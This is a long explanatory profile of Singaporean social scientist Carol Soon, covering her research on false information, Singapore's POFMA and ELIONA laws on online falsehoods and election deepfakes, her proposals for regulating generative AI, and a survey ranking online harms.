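# Carol Soon on misinformation, generative AI and regulation in Singapore

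## Carol Soon's career and Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods

Carol Soon is a Singaporean social scientist who studies who believes false information online, how it spreads, and what governments, technology companies and ordinary users can do about it. Soon is Associate Professor (Practice) and Deputy Head of the Department of Communications and New Media at the National University of Singapore (NUS). Soon did much of this research in an earlier post at the Institute of Policy Studies (IPS), a think tank within NUS, and Shawn Goh, a researcher there, co-wrote a good deal of it.

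Since October 2019, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) has allowed any Singaporean minister to order a correction to a false statement of fact. Soon and Goh gave evidence to the parliamentary committee that recommended new legislation, but the law Parliament passed was rather different from what they had asked for.

### Posts and funding

Soon earned a PhD in communications and new media at NUS and worked with the Ministry of Health in 2017 on Singapore's first citizens' jury, according to a conference biography, ServDes2020's *Carol Soon*. Soon's early research was about online politics. A biography from ACPC lists a paper on Singapore's political bloggers, which won a conference prize in 2013, and a study of media use in the 2015 general election. Another project was on what Soon called "corrosive speech", meaning online abuse of foreigners and racial minorities.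 Soon recalled in an interview with HNW (2018) that comments on some popular websites in 2012 went as far as inciting violence.

In 2023 Soon was still at IPS, as principal research fellow and head of its Society and Culture department, according to a speaker profile from TSPA, an association for online trust and safety professionals. By 2026 Soon had moved to the NUS department. The current NUS profile, *Carol Soon*, also lists Soon as vice chair of Singapore's Media Literacy Council, which promotes digital literacy; adjunct principal scientist at the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS); and member of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Information Integrity.

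Several of these bodies depend on the state whose policies Soon assesses. NUS is a public university, CATOS is part of the government's research agency, A*STAR, and the government set up the Media Literacy Council. The World Economic Forum is an international foundation, not part of the Singaporean state. The Ministry of Communications and Information also funded the study of false information that Soon and Goh began in 2019 with a survey of some 2,000 people, though they state that the findings are theirs alone. None of this shows that funding influenced any result. In 2018, Soon argued in writing against drafting the kind of new law that the government later introduced.

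### Why not "fake news"

In *Singaporeans' Susceptibility to False Information*, the report on that survey, Soon and Goh (2021) use the term "false information" and give two reasons for avoiding "fake news". Academics use "fake news" narrowly, for a fabricated story presented as journalism in order to deceive, usually for money or political influence. That leaves out rumours, hoaxes, conspiracy theories and bad reporting. Politicians use it too loosely, for any coverage they dislike, which erodes trust in the press. "False information" covers any falsehood, whatever its form or the intent behind it. Following First Draft, an organisation that studied deceptive content online, Soon and Goh distinguish misinformation, which someone shares without meaning harm, from disinformation, which someone knowingly shares to cause harm.

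Two other terms belong to later years. Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images, audio or video from what they learned in training. A deepfake is synthetic or AI-altered audio, video or imagery that imitates a real person. Doctored video was already a worry in 2018, when Soon and Goh cited an altered clip of Jakarta's governor that circulated before the city's 2017 election.

Singapore's government chose another phrase, "deliberate online falsehoods". Soon and Goh welcomed it as an improvement on "fake news", but it is also ambiguous. In the interview with HNW, Soon applied it to a rumour about plastic rice in supermarkets, while remarking that people who pass on such rumours often mean well. Whoever starts a rumour may know it is false even if the people who forward it believe it, so anyone drafting a law has to decide whose state of mind matters.

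### What Soon and Goh told Parliament in 2018

In January 2018 Parliament set up a Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods. Its ten members included the law minister, K. Shanmugam. Its remit included whether Singapore needed legislation, according to Parliament of Singapore's *Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods*. Soon and Goh were the first witnesses when the committee held hearings in March. It heard 65 witnesses over eight days, according to its chairman, Chong (2018), in *Closing Remarks by Chairman Charles Chong, Deputy Speaker of Parliament*.

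Soon and Goh had already submitted a long paper in a personal capacity, *Written Representation 62* (2018), which sorted falsehoods by the damage they could do. "Low breach" falsehoods cause anxiety and inconvenience. For instance, a website published a photograph purporting to show a collapsed roof on a Punggol housing estate, and the police and civil defence responded before residents refuted it on Facebook. "High breach" falsehoods are coordinated efforts to disrupt democratic processes or deepen divisions in society, and the main example was Russian activity around the 2016 American election. Soon and Goh knew of no publicly recorded high-breach case in Singapore and suggested that existing laws might be the reason, though it may also be that nobody had attempted such a campaign there.

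They therefore thought the state should leave most falsehoods to other people. Their earlier research on corrosive speech had found users who policed one another, and they wanted to encourage this. They also wanted fact-checkers to be independent of government, because people who distrust the authorities are more likely to believe rumours and may look elsewhere for verification when a rumour concerns the government. Schools, they argued, should teach "critical literacy", the habit of asking who made a message and why. They wanted technology companies to regulate themselves, though they conceded that a report for the German justice ministry had found companies failing to keep their voluntary promises on hate speech.

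For the cases that might still call for legal action they proposed five tests, the "5Cs":

- **Content:** is the claim verifiably false, or is it an opinion?
- **Context:** does it threaten something Singapore already protects, such as racial and religious harmony or public order?
- **Communicator's identity:** is this a member of the public, or part of a network or a foreign state's operation?
- **Communicator's intent:** is it disinformation? Soon and Goh wanted the law to leave misinformation alone.
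- **Consequence:** how far has it spread, and how likely and how imminent is the harm?

Soon and Goh applied their tests to a real case. In February 2018 a man altered a newspaper headline about a church trial so that it credited a lawyer from the governing People's Action Party with "saving" the accused from harsher penalties. On content and context alone this might count as high breach, since it could shake confidence in the courts. But the man acted alone, used no bots, was venting displeasure at the verdict and apologised quickly. Soon and Goh concluded that the case did not warrant legal action, which shows that intent can outweigh falsity in their scheme.

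They said Singapore should reinforce its existing statutes "instead of drafting a new law". The Telecommunications Act, for example, already made it a crime to transmit a message known to be false. They acknowledged that existing laws dealt poorly with the *spread* of falsehoods, and suggested extending legal definitions to social networks and news aggregators, adding a "notice and correct" rule, and requiring platforms to be more open about matters such as advertising. They also wanted an independent, non-partisan panel of academics, community leaders, educators, industry professionals and lawyers to advise the government in disputed cases, with a clear right of appeal.

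Two weeks later their position sounded softer. According to the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods' *Summary of evidence 14 March 2018 (public hearing)* (2018), Soon and Goh told members that new laws could address the gaps, and agreed that it was up to the government whether to amend old statutes or write a new one. The summary is in the committee's words and is not a transcript, so it may have left out a reservation. Still, they did not argue against a new Act in their commentary of 24 March, republished by IPS Commons as *To tackle deliberate online falsehoods, look also to non-legislative efforts*. They argued that legislation cannot be the *only* solution, because it lags behind technology and may teach citizens to rely on the authorities to tell truth from fiction.

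Goh Yihan, then dean of law at Singapore Management University, also testified on 14 March, and his proposal was closer to what happened. He recommended a new law that would let the executive act quickly, with a court's review afterwards. In September the committee published 22 recommendations, including new government powers to disrupt falsehoods swiftly, demands on technology companies and a national framework for public education (Sim, 2018, *Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehood Report*, *The Straits Times*). Parliament passed POFMA on 8 May 2019, and it took effect on 2 October.

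### How POFMA works

Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019) applies to statements of fact that at least one person in Singapore can access over the internet. A statement of fact is one that a reasonable person would take as a representation of fact. It counts as false if it is "false or misleading, whether wholly or in part", on its own or in context. Statements include moving images and sound, so a deepfake can qualify. Singapore has since added ELIONA, an election law aimed at manipulated content about candidates.

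Any minister may then issue a direction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister thinks a direction is in the public interest. The public interest includes security, public health, public finances, friendly relations with other countries, elections, and preventing hostility between groups. It also includes preventing "a diminution of public confidence" in the government or other public bodies, the ground that most obviously troubles critics. No judge or panel reviews the case beforehand. During an election period, the power passes to an alternate authority.

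The minister instructs the POFMA Office, which issues the direction. The office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 92 cases, a little over one a month since the Act took effect. A single case can involve several orders.

| Order | Who receives it | What the recipient must do | Number by 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction Direction | The person who communicated the statement | Post a correction notice; the original may stay up | 146 |
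| Stop Communication Direction | The same person | Stop making the statement available in Singapore | 0 |
| Targeted Correction Direction | A platform | Show a correction to users who access the falsehood | 39 |
| Disabling Direction | A platform | Cut off access to the falsehood in Singapore | 0 |
| General Correction Direction | Large platforms, newspapers, broadcasters, telecoms firms | Carry a correction to users or readers at large | 5 |
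| Account Restriction Direction | A large platform | Restrict fake accounts or bots | 0 |
| Access Blocking Order | An internet access provider | Block the site, for example after its owner defies a direction | 5 |

Ministers can also declare a website that has repeatedly carried falsehoods subject to POFMA directions. The operator must then warn visitors and may not profit from the site. Ministers have declared 27 sites so far, and the office has also issued three orders requiring platforms to disable access to such sites.

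A person can receive a direction even if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the statement was false. Anyone who fails to comply without reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. An organisation can be fined up to S$500,000. A platform can be fined up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction.

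Intent matters only for the separate offence of communicating a falsehood in Singapore while knowing or having reason to believe that it is false and likely to harm one of the listed interests. The maximum penalty is a S$50,000 fine and five years in prison, and both double if the person uses a bot or a fake account to spread the falsehood faster.

A recipient who disagrees must first ask the minister to vary or cancel the direction. The recipient can go to the High Court only after the minister refuses. The court may set the direction aside on three grounds: that the recipient did not communicate the statement, that the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or that compliance is technically impossible. Disagreement with the minister's view of the public interest is not a ground. The correction must stay up in the meantime unless the recipient makes a plausible case that complying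 is technically impossible and the court suspends the direction.

Parliament adopted most of the tools Soon and Goh had asked for, but few of the restraints. Corrections on platforms closely resemble "notice and correct", POFMA's definitions cover social networks and messaging services, and codes of practice under the Act require openness about political advertising. These similarities do not establish that the drafters drew on Soon and Goh. POFMA departs from their proposals in that it is a new statute, has no independent panel, and lets a minister order a correction from someone who made an honest mistake. It also protects public interests rather than individual victims as such. Since June 2026, victims have reported online harms to a separate Online Safety Commission.

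### Who receives the orders

Soon and Goh noted in 2018 a common fear that those in power would use such laws to weaken the opposition. This has become the main criticism of POFMA, which ministers have used against opposition politicians and critics of the government. The Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, received correction directions over posts about the employment of local professionals. The manpower minister refused to cancel them, and the High Court dismissed the party's challenge. In October 2021 the Court of Appeal allowed the challenge in part, on the meaning of the word "local", according to UKSLSS, a society of Singaporean law students in Britain. The courts can therefore overrule a minister on the facts, but this dispute lasted well beyond the news cycle that produced the posts.

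In 2023 the magazine Jom disputed directions from two ministers, including a direction over its coverage of the leasing of state-owned bungalows on Ridout Road. One of the ministers, Edwin Tong, had sat on the Select Committee. In October 2024 the activist Kokila Annamalai received a direction over posts that accused the government of scheduling executions arbitrarily. She refused to post the correction notice, and the home affairs minister had Meta and X show corrections instead, according to press reports collected in If Only Singaporeans' *POFMA no. 79* (2024). Annamalai went on trial in October 2026 and contested the charge of defying the order. CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) describes it as the first such trial.

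The official tally does not break down recipients by politics, so it cannot show how typical these cases are. It does show that the Act has had other uses, since 21 of the 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023 concerned COVID-19.

The government replies in the POFMA Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* that a correction leaves the original post in place, so readers can see both versions. It adds that a recipient who complies faces no criminal sanction, and that prosecution is for "malicious actors" who knowingly spread harmful falsehoods. The figures partly support this, since ministers have never used their powers to make an author stop communicating a statement or to make a platform disable one, although they have had whole sites blocked. But the reply is mostly about how mild the remedy is and doesn't settle the critics' complaint about who gets to decide. The Act still lets a minister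 make the first decision, and that minister may be the subject of the post.

Soon's own reservation about POFMA, two years into the Act, was more practical. She and Goh judged that it had "limited efficacy" on closed services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and that people would have to learn to correct their own relatives and friends. In 2018 they had already doubted that any legislation would be effective on such services.

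## Proposals on generative AI and election deepfakes, 2023–2026

In 2018, when Soon and Goh advised Parliament, making a convincing fake video still took some skill. By 2023 anyone could produce text, pictures and voices with free tools, and Soon began to write about how Singapore should regulate these tools. She set out the proposals in two IPS working papers, each co-written with a research assistant, the first on AI in general and the second on elections.

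### Voluntary rules and the case for binding ones

In 2023 Singapore governed AI mainly through voluntary guidance. Soon and Tan (2023) reviewed that guidance in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and thought it covered the right principles but lacked force.

The Personal Data Protection Commission published the Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and revised it in 2020. The framework advises organisations on how to supervise their AI systems, how much to involve humans in decisions, how to manage operations, and what to tell customers. It recommends more care where the risk is higher, but lets each organisation judge its own risk.

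AI Verify is a testing toolkit that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched as a pilot in May 2022. A company runs technical tests on its own system, works through checks on its procedures, and compares the results with 11 principles such as fairness, explainability and human oversight. The toolkit only checks what a company claims about its system and does not set an ethical standard to pass. The pilot left out three of the 11 principles, including security and data governance, for practical reasons such as a lack of established tests.

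Soon and Tan wanted some of these measures to become law. Developers would have to protect the security and privacy of the data they collect and train on, and anyone deploying a high-risk system would have to meet a baseline of quality. Companies would also have to label AI-generated content, and chatbots would have to tell users that they are not talking to a person. Soon and Tan cite a survey by the website Tooltester, in which almost 2,000 Americans recognised ChatGPT's writing less than half the time. That is a good reason to want AI-generated content identified, but it doesn't show that labels work, and people who set out to deceive will leave them off.

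Their other proposals concern people whom the guidance had largely overlooked. Singapore had close to 600 registered AI start-ups, but the official case studies covered mostly large companies. Soon and Tan therefore asked the government to consult smaller firms, which might be unable to comply with strict rules. They also wanted individuals to be able to challenge an AI system's decision and seek redress, a possibility the Model Framework mentions without giving detail. Finally, they wanted AI literacy taught in schools from the primary level onwards and to non-profit organisations, because Singapore's free courses covered how AI works but included little about its risks.

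In the paper, Soon and Tan present the European Union as a model but wrongly state that it passed its AI Act in June 2023. The European Parliament only adopted its position for negotiations with the member states that month, and final approval came on 21 May 2024. China's rules on generative AI, in effect from 15 August 2023, were therefore the only binding law in their comparison when they wrote.

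By the end of 2024 Singapore had taken up parts of this programme, mostly as more guidance:

- **Data:** in March 2024 the data protection regulator issued advisory guidelines on how the existing duties of consent, notification and accountability apply to AI.
- **Labels:** a new voluntary framework for generative AI, launched that May, includes content provenance, meaning labels, watermarks or signed metadata that show where content came from. The government also promised a code of practice under POFMA, due in 2025, that would require large platforms to be more open about manipulated content, for example by labelling it.
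- **Literacy:** the National Library Board began teaching the public about generative AI and deepfakes.

The code would put the duty on platforms, whereas Soon and Tan had proposed putting it on AI developers and deployers. None of these measures gives people a legal right to challenge an automated decision.

### The 2024 paper on elections

The second paper, *Safeguarding Elections from Threats Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (Soon and Quek, 2024), appeared in August 2024, with a general election due by November 2025. It begins with the benefits of AI for elections. AI can draft speeches and fundraising emails, which helps candidates with little money or staff. It can also translate election information for voters who speak minority languages and help fact-checkers spot fakes.

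They then describe four threats. Chatbots make things up. When AI Democracy Projects put voters' questions to five of them, about half the answers were inaccurate, though those were models from early 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026. Disinformation has also become cheap to produce. A fake phone message in Joe Biden's voice reportedly cost US$150 to make and reached thousands of voters just before the New Hampshire primary. Chatbots may also nudge voters towards particular ideologies, because of the text they learn from and the people who rate their answers in training.

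The remaining threat is the "liar's dividend", which lets a politician dismiss real footage as fake once voters know that deepfakes exist. Soon and Quek cite a compromising video of a candidate in a Turkish election, which they describe as genuine although it was called a deepfake. Unlike the other threats, this one does not require anyone to make a deepfake, and a law against deepfakes could help the liar by making the excuse sound official.

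The paper gives more evidence of deepfake incidents than of their effects. It lists the Biden call among deepfakes that "sway voters and election outcome", but reports no measurement of lost votes. A video of Indonesia's late president Suharto had 4.7 million views on X, but this doesn't show that it persuaded viewers.

Soon and Quek make five recommendations:

1. Any regulation of deepfakes should define them and make clear what it permits, judging by content, purpose and intent.
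2. Election laws should require disclosure on AI-generated campaign material, as Britain requires the promoter's name and address on digital material.
3. The government should work with technology companies on election information centres inside apps, and on chatbots that send voters to the Elections Department's website.
4. Officials should talk to the public about AI in elections on the platforms each age group uses, such as Telegram and TikTok for the young and Facebook for older voters.
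5. Officials should test any AI tool before using it to run an election, and keep control of the data.

Singapore's government was already considering a temporary ban in July 2024. The paper advised on how to define the ban and was not the source of the idea.

### What ELIONA prohibits

The government tabled a bill on election deepfakes, the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill, on 9 September 2024. MPs supported it unanimously on 15 October, and the Act, known as ELIONA, came into force on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024) entered into force* (2025).

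The Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) makes it an offence to publish content during an election period if it meets four conditions. The content must be online election advertising, meaning material that can reasonably be regarded as intended to help or hurt a candidate or party. It must be digitally generated or altered. It must show a candidate saying or doing something that he or she did not say or do. It must also be realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it. Even a small alteration can qualify, as in the Bill's illustration of an editor inserting a long pause between two sentences that the candidate did speak.

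ELIONA applies from the writ that calls the election to the close of polling. Before nomination day, it protects only people who have paid the election deposit and agreed to let the Elections Department publish their names. The Returning Officer, the official in charge of the election, can order a person, a platform or an internet provider to remove content that breaks the law or block access to it. ELIONA is narrower than the South Korean and Brazilian rules that Soon and Quek had examined.

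| | South Korea | Brazil | Singapore (ELIONA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned content | Deepfake videos for campaigning | Synthetic audio or video that harms or favours a candidacy, even with permission | Realistic false depictions of a candidate |
| Period | 90 days before polling | No clear limit | Writ to close of polling |
| Exceptions | Content that promotes voting; activities within a party | None | Private messages; authorised news agencies; others the regulations may add |
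| Heaviest penalty | Seven years in prison or 50 million won (almost S$50,000) | Loss of candidacy or office | For publishing, S$1,000 and 12 months in prison; for a platform that defies an order, S$1 million |

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said the government had considered but rejected a temporary ban on all political deepfakes. She said there is nothing inherently wrong with using AI to improve the background of a campaign picture (Teo, 2024, *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*).

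ELIONA differs from the working paper on definition, intent and labels. Soon and Quek defined a deepfake as content made by machine learning. ELIONA covers any digital method, including Photoshop, dubbing and splicing, according to MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024). The law's definition seems better, since a spliced clip can deceive voters as much as an AI clip can.

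The paper argued that the purpose of the content should count, although it acknowledged that a deepfake made without malice can still mislead. ELIONA doesn't require any intention to deceive, but it allows a defence for people who can prove that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the depiction was false. In 2018 Soon and Goh had wanted the law to leave honest mistakes alone, and this defence comes closer to that than POFMA's correction orders do.

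The paper proposed disclosure for AI-made campaign material in general. ELIONA doesn't require AI labels, and labelling content doesn't exempt it from the law. Teo reasoned that viewers may miss a label and that anyone can remove it before sharing the content.

### Soon's reaction and the liar's dividend

Soon welcomed the Bill on the day it was tabled, calling it "surgical" because it limited both the offence and the period (Chin, 2024, *Bill to combat deepfakes during election timely despite challenges*, *The Straits Times*). In Parliament, the minister, Josephine Teo, then cited Soon's support, saying Soon had noted that the Bill was "carefully calibrated" in what, when and whom it covers (Teo, 2024, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*). Soon had some connection to the government's work in this area as an adjunct scientist at CATOS, the centre that was to receive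 S$50 million of public money over five years and help build the government's detection tools.

But Soon also raised the liar's dividend that day, and the law only partly addresses it. A candidate who asks the Returning Officer to remove a video must declare that it is false, and the officer's team then makes its own technical assessment. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration can be fined up to S$2,000 and lose the seat, which should deter candidates from using the law to remove real footage. However, a candidate who tells reporters that a genuine video is fake, without filing a request, doesn't commit this offence.

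Two weeks after the Bill appeared, Soon and Quek (2024) wrote about its limits in a newspaper essay, *Go beyond laws to keep AI from tainting elections*. Soon's later commentary went beyond elections and included *In the age of AI, it's our human traits* (Soon, 2025), a July 2025 essay for *The Straits Times*.

### One invented video under both schemes

Suppose that five days before polling, a candidate's supporter uses an AI tool to copy the candidate's face and voice, and makes a 20-second video in which the candidate promises free bus travel for pensioners. The candidate has never promised this. Hoping the video will win votes, the supporter captions it "made with AI" and posts it on TikTok.

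ELIONA prohibits the video because it is digital, promotes a candidate, is false, and looks real. Neither the label nor the flattering portrayal of the candidate exempts it. If the candidate reports it, the Returning Officer can order TikTok to remove it, and the government expects platforms to respond within hours. The supporter faces a fine and up to a year in prison, and could hardly claim not to have known the clip was false.

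Soon and Quek's criteria probably give the same result, though less clearly. The clip was made with AI and concerns the election, and a reasonable person would conclude that it was meant to win votes with a false promise. But the supporter disclosed the use of AI, in line with the second recommendation, and the paper doesn't settle whether disclosure makes a misleading clip acceptable.

If the supporter had instead spliced the promise together by hand from real speeches, ELIONA would cover the clip but the paper's definition would not. The reverse would be true if the video showed a popular actor endorsing the candidate. Teo defended leaving such videos out of the law by asking how famous a person would have to be to qualify, and who would decide.

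The supporter is exempt when sending the clip to a family chat, but not when sending it to a WhatsApp group of 500 people who discuss current affairs, because "random people" can join the group, as a spokesperson told Mothership (2024).

The law may also stop candidates from using deepfakes of themselves. Teo told MPs that a video of a candidate reading a speech would be illegal if AI had generated the footage, even if a human had written the words. The Bill has no exception for consent. In India, one politician's party used AI to make him appear to speak in different dialects. The Bill's wording would probably make it illegal for a Singaporean candidate to do the same, which would deprive candidates of a cheap way to reach voters in a country with four official languages.

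### The free-speech objection

ELIONA lets an official remove political speech in the last days of a campaign. Content meets the law's test of realism if some members of the public would reasonably believe it. Applying the test is partly a matter of judgement, which Teo admitted is "not an exact science". MPs from several parties asked about satire, wrongful removals and impartiality. After the vote, Bryan Lim, vice-chairman of the opposition Singapore Democratic Party, questioned whether the law would apply fairly to opposition candidates, according to The Online Citizen's *SDP vice-chairman raises concerns over election advertising law amid upcoming elections* (2024).

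The government mainly replies that the offence is narrow. It doesn't cover opinions, criticism or true footage, and most memes and caricatures are too obviously unreal to count. The Returning Officer applies the same test to every party, regardless of whom a fake helps. The public is told of each order, and a person whose post has been taken down can appeal to the officer and then ask a court to review the decision. Teo also pointed to Slovakia in 2023, where fake audio of a politician discussing vote-rigging spread just before the pre-election silence, too late for an effective rebuttal.

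This is a better defence than the government's defence of POFMA, because the prohibited content is far narrower and a minister doesn't normally make the decision. It is weakest on timing, because in a campaign as short as Singapore's in 2025, which lasted nine days, a wrongful removal could do its damage before a court hears the appeal, just as a fake could before anyone corrects it.

Some MPs wanted the law to go further. In *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill* (He, 2024), opposition MP He Ting Ru supported the Bill but questioned its exemptions for news agencies and private chats. The exemption for private chats leaves open the gap that Soon and Goh had seen in POFMA on closed messaging services.

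### The 2025 election and the fakes of 2026

The ban first applied when the writ for the general election was issued on 15 April 2025. Shortly before, former president Halimah Yacob had made a police report about a deepfake video of herself (Marketing-Interactive, 2025). ELIONA did not cover the video because she was not a candidate and the election period had not begun.

After the vote on 3 May, Teo judged that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes or large coordinated campaigns, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister* (2025). A weaker source, Connected to India's *Singapore General Elections*, mentions a surge of AI videos on TikTok from the day of the writ. Both may be right, since much AI-made election content is harmless. The law may have deterred malicious use, or few people may have planned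 any, so the lack of a spike doesn't show that the law worked.

The best-documented removals concerned real people's posts. The home affairs ministry and the Elections Department announced that IMDA had ordered Meta on 25 April to block several Facebook posts by foreigners who were trying to influence the vote (MHA, 2025). One was by an official of the Malaysian party PAS who had expressed support for a candidate. The ban on election advertising by foreigners is older than ELIONA, but ELIONA extended the Returning Officer's power to issue such orders to cover it.

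AI-made falsehoods about Singapore appeared in large numbers a year later, when no election was under way. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026), published on 13 July, reported about 500 videos that made false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia and had more than 3 million views in total. Two weeks later, CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) described clips that used the likeness of Alibaba's founder to mix praise of Singapore with falsehoods. The clips had drawn more than a million views.

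The same month, a minister answered questions in Parliament about 14 posts, mostly in Chinese, that the government had blocked for suggesting that Indians were overrunning Singapore. These belong to a different category because, according to Hamzah (2026) in *More fake, AI content entering S'pore's online space*, they selectively used pictures and footage of crowded streets and a religious festival. The posts probably came from a platform based in China, but the minister had no evidence that any government or organisation had coordinated them.

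ELIONA does not cover this material, because it involved no election or candidate. POFMA can be used against false statements at any time. The labels that Soon and Tan proposed in 2023 might have helped viewers of the TikTok and YouTube videos, but an "AI-generated" label does not help when real footage is presented with a false story. In November 2026 TikTok launched a tool that lets politicians and popular accounts find and report AI content that uses their image without consent, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). The tool could help a public figure in Jack Ma's position, but it is unlikely to detect the women in the July videos if, as it seems, they are not copies of anyone.

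## Research on online harms and the laws against them, 2025–2026

By 2022 Soon had expanded from studying falsehoods to studying online harms more broadly, working with Chew Han Ei, a researcher at IPS. Online harms are injuries done through online content or conduct, including harassment, image-based abuse, scams and false information. They often have a particular victim. For example, a correction under POFMA does little for someone whose nude images are circulating, who mostly needs the images taken down quickly.

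### The laws of 2022 to 2025

In 2022 the government introduced a bill that would let it block "egregious" online content. In *Singapore's online safety bill may be a double-edged sword, analysts say*, Soon told Sim and Lim that regulating content would always be a "gargantuan task" because of the "grey areas" involved. Much of the bill dealt with content that few people defend, such as child sexual exploitation and the advocacy of suicide, violence or terrorism. Its other categories, risks to public health and threats to racial and religious harmony, are more open to dispute.

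Soon, Chew and Lim Sun Sun, a professor at Singapore Management University, wrote a newspaper commentary that November about content that falls short of "egregious", such as dangerous social media challenges. They also objected to the terms "revenge porn", which can suggest that the victim did something to deserve it, and "sexting", which can make abuse sound trivial (Chew, Soon and Kaur, 2025, *Online Harms in Singapore*).

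Parliament passed the bill as the Online Safety (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2022. A code of practice that followed in July 2023 requires six designated social media services to limit users' exposure to harmful content, give them ways to report it, and account to the regulator, IMDA, each year for their efforts. The Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 lets government agencies order people and online services to stop or restrict content linked to crimes such as scams and drug offences. A code for app stores to protect children came in early 2025.

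### Sorting the laws by what they act on

By 2025 Singapore had so many laws against online harms that Chew, Soon and Chia (2025) compared them to "an alphabet soup" in *Borrowing Berlo*. They proposed sorting the laws by function instead of by date. They took the functions from David Berlo's 1960 model of communication, in which a sender passes a message through a channel to a receiver, and they added feedback. Natalie Chia is director of research at SG Her Empowerment, a non-profit that supports girls and women.

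| Heading | Question | Laws listed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is doing harm? | Protection from Harassment Act; Computer Misuse Act; Online Criminal Harms Act |
| Message | What content is harmful? | POFMA; Online Safety Act 2022; ELIONA |
| Channel | Which services carry it? | Online Safety Act 2022; Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act; Online Criminal Harms Act; ELIONA |
| Receiver | Who is harmed, and what protects them? | Protection from Harassment Act; the 2023 code of practice |
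| Feedback | How do regulators check compliance? | Online Safety Act 2022; POFMA |

Many laws serve several purposes, so they appear more than once. Some of the examples fit well, such as the one under "sender" of a former university researcher who sent a student 116 emails, ignored a protection order and was fined S$8,000. Others fit badly. Under "channel", the example for the Online Safety Act is IMDA's suspension of a news site's licence over undeclared funding in 2021, before the Act existed. The paper also calls the minister the "receiver" in a POFMA case, although it defines the receiver as the person harmed.

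To see how the scheme works in practice, take a woman whose colleague uses an AI tool to turn her holiday photographs into a nude image. He posts it in a Telegram group of 60 people, and several of them forward it. In July 2025, when the paper came out, the five headings would have led her to the following:

- **Sender:** the colleague, and arguably everyone who forwarded the image. The Protection from Harassment Act might support a prosecution or a protection order.
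- **Message:** nothing that clearly fits. POFMA is for falsehoods that affect the public interest, ELIONA protects election candidates, and the 2022 Act's list doesn't obviously include a nude image of an adult.
- **Channel:** Telegram. An agency could use the Online Criminal Harms Act if it suspected a listed crime, but the code of practice binds only designated social media services.
- **Receiver:** the woman herself, who could apply for a protection order and sue for damages. The court that handles such orders received 631 applications in 2024, up from 346 in 2021.
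- **Feedback:** platforms' annual reports, which would tell her nothing about her own case.

The exercise is more useful to a legislator than to her. It shows a gap under "message", but it lists the same Act under two headings and doesn't cover whom she should contact first, what evidence she should keep or how long she will wait. The Penal Code, which can also apply to such images, isn't listed under any heading.

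Chew and colleagues write that officials should not use the framework "as-is" with the public, and should translate it into plain language with concrete examples. But they report no test of whether the framework helps anyone understand the law, even though public confusion was their reason for writing. In a simple trial, researchers could give one group the framework and another a list of the Acts, then ask both what they would do about an image like the one above. A plain guide arranged by type of harm might well work better than either.

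### How Singaporeans rank online harms

*Online Harms in Singapore* offers much more evidence. The digital ministry funded the three-phase study. Chew and colleagues first reviewed 21 laws and codes, the rules of 21 platforms and 47 earlier studies. They then held ten focus groups with 79 people in late 2024, while SG Her Empowerment interviewed 12 victims and eight people who support victims, such as lawyers and counsellors. In March 2025 they surveyed 600 citizens and permanent residents aged 17 and over.

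The sample came from a commercial online panel and roughly matched the population by sex. People aged 55 and over were under-represented, so the researchers weighted the responses by age. The survey was only in English, so it missed residents who don't read English comfortably, and weighting by age can't correct for that.

Survey respondents chose between harms because people who rate each harm separately tend to call everything serious. Each respondent saw 12 sets of four harms and picked the most and least severe in each set. Each of the 16 harms appeared three times per person and 1,800 times in all. A harm's score is the number of times people chose it as most severe minus the number of times they chose it as least severe. The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate each harm's share of overall concern. If people had thought all 16 equally severe, each harm's share would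 have been 6.25%.

| Harm | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate images recorded without consent | +578 | 10.8% |
| Promotion of self-harm, suicide or eating disorders | +335 | 8.9% |
| Targeted harassment | +292 | 8.0% |
| Doxxing (posting someone's personal details to harass them) | +180 | 7.4% |
| Content endangering public health during a crisis | +56 | 6.6% |
| Cyberbullying | −40 | 5.9% |
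| Misinformation about health risks | −243 | 4.6% |
| "Misuse of inauthentic material", such as malicious deepfakes | −291 | 4.0% |
| False statements about an individual | −321 | 3.6% |
| Statements instigating disproportionate harm, such as "cancel" campaigns | −475 | 3.1% |

False information, which Soon had studied for years, ranked near the bottom unless there was a health crisis. Chew and colleagues suggest that POFMA may have reassured people, or that people have come to see falsehoods as a normal part of life online. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. A low rank means only that people think other harms are worse, and they may still consider false information serious. The list also left out child sexual abuse, terrorism and organised crime, which the focus groups had already placed at the top. Scams were left out too.

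Malicious deepfakes ranked 13th of the 16 harms overall, 11th among women and 15th among men. The shares imply that a respondent choosing between malicious deepfakes and intimate images recorded without consent would call the intimate images worse about 73% of the time (10.8 / (10.8 + 4.0)).

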